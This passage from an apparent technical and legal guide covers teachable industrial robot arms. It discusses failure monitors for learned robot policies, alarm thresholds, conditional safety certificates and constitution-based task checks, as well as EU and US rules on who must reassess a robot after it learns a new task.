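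Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, treat unfamiliar input as a sign of failure, so they can train their detector only on successful runs. This suits a workshop, which cannot collect examples of everything that might go wrong. But unfamiliar input does not always mean the robot will fail. In one test, someone pulled away a towel the robot was folding, and the robot could sometimes recover and finish.

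*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when recent images are unfamiliar and the policy's planned movements are also unusually uncertain.

#### Where to set the alarm

Each monitor produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A common method is conformal prediction. The workshop records the highest score in each of n successful runs and sorts these scores from low to high. To keep false alarms at or below a rate α, it takes the score in position

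k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. If new runs resemble the recorded ones, a successful run will exceed this score with a probability of at most α.

The number of successful runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With ten runs, the lowest possible α is 1/11, or about 9%. The assembler's 40 trial runs would allow 1/41, or about 2.4%, which could still mean about 23 false alarms in a shift of 960 cycles. The method also guarantees nothing about missed failures, because it uses only successful runs.

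*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds failed runs to the calibration to limit both false alarms and missed failures. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, reads the VLA's internal signals and takes less than a millisecond per step. If the data cannot support the requested error rates, the method sets no threshold. This helps a non-expert, who would otherwise have no sign that the monitor was not good enough.

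#### What the experiments found

The table shows results from both groups. For FIPER, an alarm at any time during a failed run counts as a detection, but for VLA-TuG the alarm must come no later than the failure, which is harder to achieve.

| Monitor and setting | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, both signs, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |
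| FIPER, either sign, stricter threshold | 98% | 82% |
| VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | 58% | 10% |
| VLA-TuG, new tasks | 37% | 16% |

FIPER's figures are averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Its false-alarm guarantee does not apply to the sensitive threshold, which detected 91% of failures. VLA-TuG's figures come from simulation, with targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection. The method returned no threshold in seven of 14 runs. Podolinsky and colleagues used a real arm with eight tasks, but had only 12 to 14 successful runs for each calibration, too few to certify both error rates reliably.

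False alarms would be a bigger problem in a workshop than these percentages suggest, because most cycles succeed. If 5% of the 960 cycles in a shift fail, there are 48 failures and 912 successes. At VLA-TuG's rates for familiar tasks, the monitor would warn of about 28 failures in time, miss or detect too late about 20, and raise about 95 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real would be

28 / (28 + 95) ≈ 23%

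The arm would stop for no reason about every five minutes, and the assembler would soon lose trust in the alarms. In the simulated runs, where 58% of attempts failed, an alarm was much more likely to be right.

Other results also depend heavily on the tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that a monitor called Sentinel detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. Sentinel checks for contradictory plans and uses a vision-language model to check for lack of progress. Römer and colleagues tested the check for contradictory plans alone on their five tasks. Its accuracy averaged 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was no better than guessing on a block-sorting task.

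Thresholds can also stop working when the surroundings change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a monitor on runs with added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. On a real arm with one of two VLAs, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are right, from 0.41 to 0.54. But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because the policy failed so often. With the second VLA, the improved monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. The training method helps, and a workshop should copy it by including evening light and half-empty bins in its calibration runs, but F1 is a poor guide to how useful a monitor would be on a task that usually succeeds.

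All these experiments measure failure at the task. Podolinsky and colleagues sort failures into ten types, such as a bad grasp, the wrong object or no progress, but contact with a person is not among them. An arm that places every part correctly while sweeping past someone's face would count as a success. Failure monitors therefore protect production better than they protect people, although erratic movement can endanger both.

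### Certificates with conditions

The filter depends on the distance sensors, and the failure monitor depends on conditions that resemble its calibration runs. An integrator can state these dependencies in a conditional certificate, promising a certain level of safety as long as the listed conditions hold. The integrator assesses this promise in advance, and the controller checks the conditions during operation.

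Rushby outlines a way to organise this. Each component has a normal guarantee at level 0 and weaker guarantees at higher levels. If a component's own faults are no worse than level i, and everything it depends on delivers level i or better, it must also deliver level i or better. For five components with four levels each, the integrator then has to argue for four levels instead of analysing 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

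An illustrative certificate for the workshop's arm might look like this.

| Level | Conditions in operation | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All sensors work, the part matches the list, nobody is near | Move at the full validated speed |
| 1 | The scanner is uncertain or detects somebody, and the part matches | Move at the speed for close contact |
| 2 | The part is unknown, or its weight does not match | Return the part to the bin slowly, if the way is clear |
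| 3 | The arm cannot rely on its force or position sensors | Brake and hold still |

The certificate can still rely on false information, because a faulty scanner might report that it is working perfectly. Rushby suggests either trusting only components certified to report their own faults and fail cleanly, or comparing several redundant ones. A condition like "this scene resembles the lesson" is harder to verify, because the only available check is a learned monitor with the error rates described above.

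### Choosing a safe response

A monitor protects people only if the arm responds to its alarm. The usual response is to stop, but stopping can itself cause harm, as with the dressing robot or a trapped finger. The risk also depends on how the arm stops. If it cuts the power, some grippers open and drop the part. If it brakes and then holds its position under power, the gripper keeps hold of the part, but a trapped person needs another way to get free.

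Agia argues that erratic movement needs a fast response, while the response can be slower when a robot has merely stopped making progress. The workshop's controller could brake at once when the policy's plans contradict each other, and call the assembler when the arm has hovered over the bin for ten seconds.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest having the monitor predict the type of failure, then using that prediction to choose whether the robot should stop, try again or hand over to a person. On new simulated tasks, the right type was among the monitor's top three predictions in 56% to 60% of cases, with all types weighted equally. That is too low for deciding whether the robot should hold on or let go. The integrator should set a default response for each stage of the task and use the prediction only to tell the assembler what may have gone wrong.

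Another attempt is a new movement with its own risks. In demonstrations, Podolinsky and colleagues paused the policy after an alarm, moved the gripper towards the target and let the policy continue. This kept a bowl from landing in the wrong compartment. At a shared bench, the correction would also have to pass through the safety filter, and the arm should not make it while somebody's hands are at the fixture.

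If a part is doubtful, it is best to stop the arm before it brings the part near anyone. The integrator can build a pause into the task at a point above the bin where the arm can stop, hold the part or release it without harm, and place as many checks as possible at that point.

### Hazards of meaning

Distance and speed do not capture every danger. Moving a sponge past somebody's face at a distance of 40 centimetres is not alarming, but making the same movement with a knife is. To treat the two differently, the robot needs information about what it is carrying and why that matters.

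Google DeepMind tried written rules in *AutoRT*, an early system for collecting robot data (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). The system ran up to about 20 robots at a time in four office buildings and collected 77,000 trials over seven months. A vision-language model described what each robot's camera showed, and a language model proposed tasks. The prompt contained a "robot constitution", which included rules against handling sharp objects, involving people or animals, and lifting anything heavier than a book. The language model then checked its own proposals against the rules.

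In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, people judged 31 unsafe or impossible. The check rejected 17 of these (55%), along with 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for remote human operators, who refused to carry them out.

Ahn and colleagues tested the rules by putting sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people in front of the robot and telling the model to suggest harmful tasks. The check rejected 34 of 36 unsuitable tasks with the rules but only four without them. Openly harmful proposals are probably easier to recognise than the borderline ones in ordinary use. As further safeguards, the robots paused when the force on a joint exceeded a limit, a person kept them all in sight unless a barrier surrounded them, and staff removed unsafe objects beforehand.

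The 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier suggest that newer systems check words better than movements. SafeGate stopped every unsafe written command, but models in ResponsibleRobotBench completed hazardous tasks unsafely, and most of the strictest judges in WAtcher reacted to the knife wherever the hand was. A system can apply a rule such as "do not handle sharp objects" using only the object's name, but to apply "do not carry a knife past a face" it must also judge the path, which language models do badly.

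A sensible division of labour is to let the model identify the object and let the filter deal with distances. If the model labels a part as sharp, the controller could raise the minimum distance from 0.3 to 0.6 metres. For a person 0.5 metres away, h is then −0.1, and the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −2 × (−0.1) = 0.2 m/s

The arm now has to move away at 0.2 metres per second or more at first, and the required speed falls towards zero as the distance approaches 0.6 metres. The model should be able to tighten limits but never relax them. The workshop loses time if the model mistakes a housing for a knife. If it mistakes a knife for a housing, the arm keeps to the ordinary limits, so the person is no worse off than without the model. However, people might come to rely on the extra distance and reach closer.

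### Whether these layers can count as safety functions

Any of these layers becomes a safety function once the risk assessment relies on it, because its failure would then increase the risk. It must be as dependable as the other safety functions.

The barrier filter has the best prospects. It uses only ordinary arithmetic, so engineers can verify the program and run it on a controller with duplicate channels. With a safety-rated scanner, it could in principle reach the performance level that an industrial arm needs. If a learned camera system measures the distance instead, the protection is only as dependable as that system.

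Failure monitors are very far from this standard. Assume that a policy makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 cycles, at 120 cycles an hour, and that a monitor detects 91% of these movements, although nobody has measured this for dangerous movements. The monitor would then miss

120 × 0.001 × 0.09 ≈ 0.011 dangerous movements per hour

That is about 24,000 times the rate of dangerous failure that ISO accepts for a robot's safety functions. Checks on meaning have similar problems, since even two misses in 36 is a high rate for a check that protects a person from a knife. More test runs would help only up to a point. According to Rushby, software failure rates can be measured directly only down to about one in 1,000.

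ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but they don't have sufficient methods for the third. The report also considers how a system uses AI, since AI within a safety function needs much stronger evidence than AI that is fully separate from it. One architecture it describes puts a supervising function around the AI to keep its behaviour within safe limits, as the barrier filter does here. Because a technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, started work on a specification, TS 22440, to set them.

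In the EU, a learned monitor used as a safety function may also need the independent assessment described earlier, which a small workshop would find very hard to arrange. The workshop can still install such a monitor, but the integrator should do the risk assessment as if it were absent. If the risk is too high without the monitor, the task needs a better gripper, a scanner or a different path.

### A bracket in the housing bin

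The controller has locked the bracket policy, so the arm should encounter a bracket only by accident. For example, if somebody tips brackets into a housing bin and the assembler skips the weighing, the arm will reach for a bracket while running the housing policy.

| Layer | What happens with the bracket | Can the risk assessment rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bin code | The code matches, so the arm starts | Only to identify the bin |
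| Weight check above the bin | Detects a 2-kilogram bracket, but may accept one as light as a housing | Yes, if the whole chain is dependable enough |
| Barrier filter with a rated scanner | Keeps the set distance, but does not detect the edge | Yes, after verification, for distance only |
| Failure monitor | May react to the unfamiliar metal, but may stay silent if the arm grips it well | No |
| Check for sharp objects | Stops the task if the camera model recognises the edge | No |

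The failure monitor may be least useful when the policy is most capable. If the arm places brackets as reliably as it did in the 40 trial runs, there is no task failure to detect. Calibrating the monitor on those runs would make it even less likely to flag brackets, because it would treat them as normal. The workshop should therefore calibrate it only on runs with listed parts.

The arm should lift the part straight up, pause above the bin and do the weight and camera checks there. If either check fails, the arm lowers the part back into the bin and waits. Lowering the part is safe only if nobody is reaching into the bin, so the scanner or a simple guard has to cover the opening. If an alarm comes later, when the edge is already beside the assembler's hands, the arm should brake, keep the gripper closed and hold its position until the assembler has moved clear and pressed a button.

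A light bracket that the camera model fails to recognise would still reach the fixture. To block it without relying on a learned check, the integrator could add a gauge above the bin, with a slot that a housing fits through but a bracket does not. The gauge would need no training data, and the integrator could test it with every part in the storeroom.

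## Who must reassess the robot after it learns a new task

Under the workshop's procedure, the bracket goes to the integrator, who writes a second envelope, but the procedure does not settle who is legally responsible for the result. In the EU, that depends mainly on how the new task affects the robot's safety, and a firm that only meant to use a robot can legally become its manufacturer.

### What counts as a substantial modification

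Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine is a substantial modification if it meets four conditions:

- Somebody makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The hazard or risk requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

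Murphy (2026) recalls in *Machine head* that the old Machinery Directive gave little guidance on which upgrades needed a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the legal safety requirements. Manufacturers, integrators and safety consultants therefore had to judge for themselves.

Teaching a task probably counts as a digital modification. *Transformation of machinery* (van der Heijden and van Leeuwen, 2024), guidance for the Dutch industry federation FME, treats any new or changed program as one. An employer would be unwise to argue that an assembler who uses the arm's own teaching function is operating the machine, not modifying it, because then no taught task could ever be a substantial modification, however dangerous.

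The table shows how the four conditions apply to three taught tasks. In the third, the assembler replaces the gripper with a powered cutter and teaches the arm to trim excess plastic from the housings.

| Condition | Another listed housing | The sharp bracket | The cutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after sale | Yes | Yes | Yes, to both the policy and the tool |
| Not foreseen or planned | No, the envelope covers it | Yes | Yes |
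| New hazard or higher risk | No | Yes, cuts | Yes, a powered blade and flying chips |
| Specified new measures | No | Depends on the remedy | Yes, a guard that stops the blade when somebody opens it |
| Substantial modification? | No | Possibly | Yes |

The housing does not meet the second condition because the integrator planned for it. In a similar case, van der Heijden and van Leeuwen describe a sorting machine that runs at 1.5 metres per second, although its manufacturer designed the safety measures for 2.5. Raising the speed to 2.5 is not a substantial modification, even though it requires an extra motor. This supports assessing an envelope for the worst task it permits.

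The bracket meets the first three conditions. The integrator had to anticipate that somebody might try one, but anticipating a misuse to prevent it is hardly the same as planning for it. The fourth condition depends on the remedy. If blunting the edges or fitting a gripper that covers them is enough, nobody has to alter the safety control system, and the modification is not substantial. If the task needs a scanner connected to the safety controller, the modification is substantial even if the workshop doesn't install one, because the test is what the risk requires.

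The regulation does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned a change, which matters for the integrator's second envelope. If planning after the sale were enough, a manufacturer's own later changes could never count as substantial. It is safer to assume that the original assessment must include the plan. An integrator who adds a scanner for the brackets months later should therefore treat the result as a substantial modification.

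### The gap between a harmless change and a new machine

Many taught tasks make a robot more dangerous without making it a new machine in law. For example, the arm might carry a hot part or move past somebody's face. If using a different container or path reduces the risk enough, the fourth condition is not met and nobody has to repeat the conformity assessment.

The Dutch guidance avoids most of this gap with a broader reading of the definition. Under its flowchart, an unplanned change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk; the fourth condition is not applied. In one example, a wrapping machine is adapted to take 60-kilogram rolls of foil instead of 20-kilogram ones. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen consider this substantial because lifting the heavier rolls could injure workers, but they do not identify a guard or structural measure that the change requires. On their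 reading, the bracket would be a substantial modification regardless of how the risk is remedied.

The regulation's wording fits the narrower reading better, because the required measures are part of the definition. The broader reading is safer for workers, but a small firm that had to produce a new declaration after every risky lesson might stop reporting lessons.

Official guidance does not yet settle who must reassess a robot after it learns a new task. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, but none covers substantial modification. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that the official guide will not be binding. In the meantime, a factory-equipment supplier recommends the German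 labour ministry's interpretation paper, which was written for the old directive.

DIGITALEUROPE complains in *The Download* (2024) that the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation, the general product safety law and the Cyber Resilience Act define substantial modification inconsistently. The European Parliament has called for a harmonised definition and a standard procedure for applying it. Such a procedure would be especially useful for taught tasks, because a workshop may have to decide every week whether a new task is a substantial modification.

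### Who becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, whoever carries out a substantial modification to a robot counts as its manufacturer, even if they never sell it. An assembler who teaches the robot a task at work presumably acts for the employer, so the employer would take on the manufacturer's duties if the teaching is a substantial modification. If an outside integrator makes the change, the integrator takes on those duties.

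The new manufacturer must assess the machine, compile its technical documentation, provide instructions, declare on its sole responsibility that the machine meets the requirements, and affix the CE marking. The manufacturer must keep the documentation for at least ten years. It must assess the machine against the law in force at the time of the change, so a robot bought under the old directive may have to meet newer requirements. If the change affects only one machine in a production line, these duties cover only that machine.

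The workshop can normally do its own assessment of a robot with conventional safety functions. But if it deals with the bracket by adding a self-evolving camera system as a safety function, it also needs a notified body.

The technical documentation may be the hardest part. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen note that a customer cannot require the original manufacturer to hand over its technical file. The workshop could buy the file, subcontract work to the manufacturer, or reconstruct missing information through tests. Tests can establish how much load a steel frame can bear, but they are a much weaker substitute for knowing how a policy was trained. Anyone buying a teachable robot should therefore agree on access to this information before signing the contract.

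### Home robots

Article 18 exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. Someone who teaches their own home robot to chop vegetables does not become its manufacturer, even if the new task would otherwise be a substantial modification.

This is reasonable, since few people could compile a technical file for a home robot. But it leaves nobody with a manufacturer's duties for the modified robot, and a home usually has no employer to assess the risk. Children and visitors near the robot have to rely on the safeguards the original manufacturer built into it. Task envelopes that the robot itself enforces therefore matter more at home than in a factory.

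The exception depends on who makes the change. A paid carer who teaches the same robot in the same kitchen is acting professionally, so the exception would not apply. It also seems not to cover someone who modifies a robot for a neighbour.

Some home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot that cleans or cooks could count as one. The EU's general product safety law would then be relevant. Under that law, a change can count as a substantial modification even if it doesn't make new protective measures necessary, but the law also exempts changes that consumers make for their own use.

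### The employer's separate duty

Employers must assess work equipment whether or not a modification is substantial. Directive 2009/104/EC requires employers in the EU to provide equipment that workers can use safely and to keep it safe throughout its working life. Where equipment can deteriorate dangerously, a competent person must also inspect it after events such as modification work or accidents.

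For a change that is not substantial, van der Heijden and van Leeuwen assign all the work to the employer, who has to assess the risk, verify that the equipment is safe and update the instructions. The employer should also check whether operators need new training and whether the maintenance and inspection plans still fit. The employer can pay an integrator to do the work but remains responsible for it.

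Employers' duties therefore partly fill the gap in the definition. If the workshop deals with the bracket by blunting its edges, it still has to assess the new task. A new manufacturer must show that the robot meets the current requirements for new machines and sign a declaration, while an employer has to meet only the minimum requirements for work equipment, without a new declaration. EU countries may add stricter rules on use, such as regular inspections.

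The directive protects workers, so it may not help somebody who runs a workshop alone. That person is still a professional user and can become a manufacturer under Article 18.

### The position in the United States

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 18. OSHA has no robot-specific standard, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The employer must therefore address the hazard from the bracket's edge, even though teaching the robot the task does not make the workshop a manufacturer.

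ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the current US version of ISO 10218, adopts the 2025 edition, while OSHA's robotics chapter is based on an older version. The 2025 standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use industry standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised, so an employer that integrates its own robots would do well to follow the new standard.

The American approach avoids a sharp legal boundary between a modified robot and a new one. But no specific event forces anyone to produce a new declaration, so a poor reassessment may go unnoticed until an inspection or an accident.

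State product liability law can also make the original manufacturer pay for an injury. Manufacturers often argue in their defense that the user altered the product. That argument should be weaker for a robot sold on the promise that anyone can teach it.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that protect people from machines. These requirements were going to apply directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, ended this plan. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given by the Parliament and the member states. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

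The changes will also apply in Northern Ireland. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, and risk and quality management among the subjects the act must cover. The act must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The main argument for the change is that it reduces duplication. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The change would also help a workshop that became a manufacturer under Article 18, because it would have only one set of requirements to follow.

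The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects, arguing in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways of avoiding duplication and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but the ETUC points out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. It also wants responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure.

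The ETUC is right about the uncertainty, and the new regulation describes the existing ways of avoiding duplication. But the "two-year limbo" is less of a loss than it sounds. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products did not apply yet, and the same regulation postponed them until 2 August 2028 for products that remain under the Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will wait no longer than those products. The Machinery Regulation also has some rules of its own for machines that learn.

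A more lasting gap may arise because the list of articles that the Commission must reflect in the delegated act omits Article 26 of the AI Act. Under that article, employers that use a high-risk system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before introducing it. Other employment law requires consultation on new technology, but the delegated act does not have to restore these specific duties.

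The delegated act may also have little effect on taught tasks. In machinery, the high-risk category depends on whether the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and on whether the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A camera system that uses a learned model to detect hands and stop the arm could qualify. A learned policy that only moves housings probably would not if conventional safety functions protect people, even though a dangerous movement could still injure someone.

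KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, which may help explain why so much is still undecided. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission also envisages a separate request for standards on AI in machinery. By November, the editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts of the official guide on AI safety functions.

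### Records for each taught task

The records should let someone who was not at the lesson work out what the robot learned and why the workshop accepted it. The table separates EU legal duties from good practice.

| Record | What to keep | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Name, date and relevant training | Training for operators; naming the teacher is good practice |
| Data | Demonstrations, corrections, part, tool and bin position | Good practice for an ordinary taught task |
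| Version | The policy file, its checksum and the supplier's software version | The machine must record software changes; keeping every policy file is good practice |
| Checks | Results of the envelope check, trial runs and contact measurements | A risk assessment; the exact tests are good practice |
| Approval | Who approved the task, any "unsure" answers and why the change is not substantial | No set form; a written explanation is the employer's best evidence |
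| Incidents | Injuries, near misses and unexplained stops, with the policy version in use | A list of accidents that keep a worker off work for more than three days; the rest is good practice |
| Substantial modification | Technical documentation, declaration and instructions | All required; the file and declaration for at least ten years |

The robot should come with a software log, because the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to build one in. Murphy explains that this log of interventions and updates must remain available for five years after each upload. The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. The workshop should save its own copy of the ordinary policy that moved the part, because neither requirement guarantees one.

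For changes that are not substantial, van der Heijden and van Leeuwen strongly recommend a "modification file" that records the situation before and after the change, the risk assessment, the reason the change is not substantial, and tests of all safety-related functions. The workshop could create one file for the envelope and add a page for each lesson, instead of repeating the full explanation for every listed housing.

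Recordings of a lesson may show the assembler's face, hands and mistakes, so data protection law applies. The records should also show what the robot allowed and which warnings it gave. Otherwise, after an accident, they could make the assembler look responsible for a hazard that the integrator should have prevented.

### When to reassess

Any new policy version needs at least the checks for a learned task. The following changes also call for a new look at the risk assessment:

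- **The part:** it is not on the list, or a new supplier delivers it with sharper edges or a different weight.
- **The equipment:** somebody changes the gripper, tool, fixture or a safety sensor.
- **The settings:** somebody changes a safety limit, or the checksum no longer matches.
- **The place:** the robot, bin or fixture moves outside its approved position.
- **The people:** new staff, visitors or another shift start working within reach.
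- **The software:** the supplier updates the learning system, the controller or a monitor.
- **Experience:** someone has a near miss, or the same unexplained stop keeps happening.

Reassessing the robot after these events is good practice, but most of them will not create a legally new machine. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen give the example of a production line that a firm takes apart and rebuilds unchanged in another country. They do not count this as a modification, but they still want the firm to test every safety-critical point as if the line were new.

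Small changes can also add up. Suppose that ten lessons each make the arm pass the fixture 3% faster, while it stays below its monitored limit. The total increase in speed is

1.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 34%

The arm now has about 81% more kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The workshop should therefore compare each new policy with the version the integrator assessed, as well as with the previous one.

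If the robot injures somebody, or the workshop discovers that the robot has been running an unapproved task, the workshop should immediately stop the robot, lock its policy, and save a copy of the policy with the logs before anybody corrects the robot. Otherwise, the next lesson could overwrite the version that investigators need.
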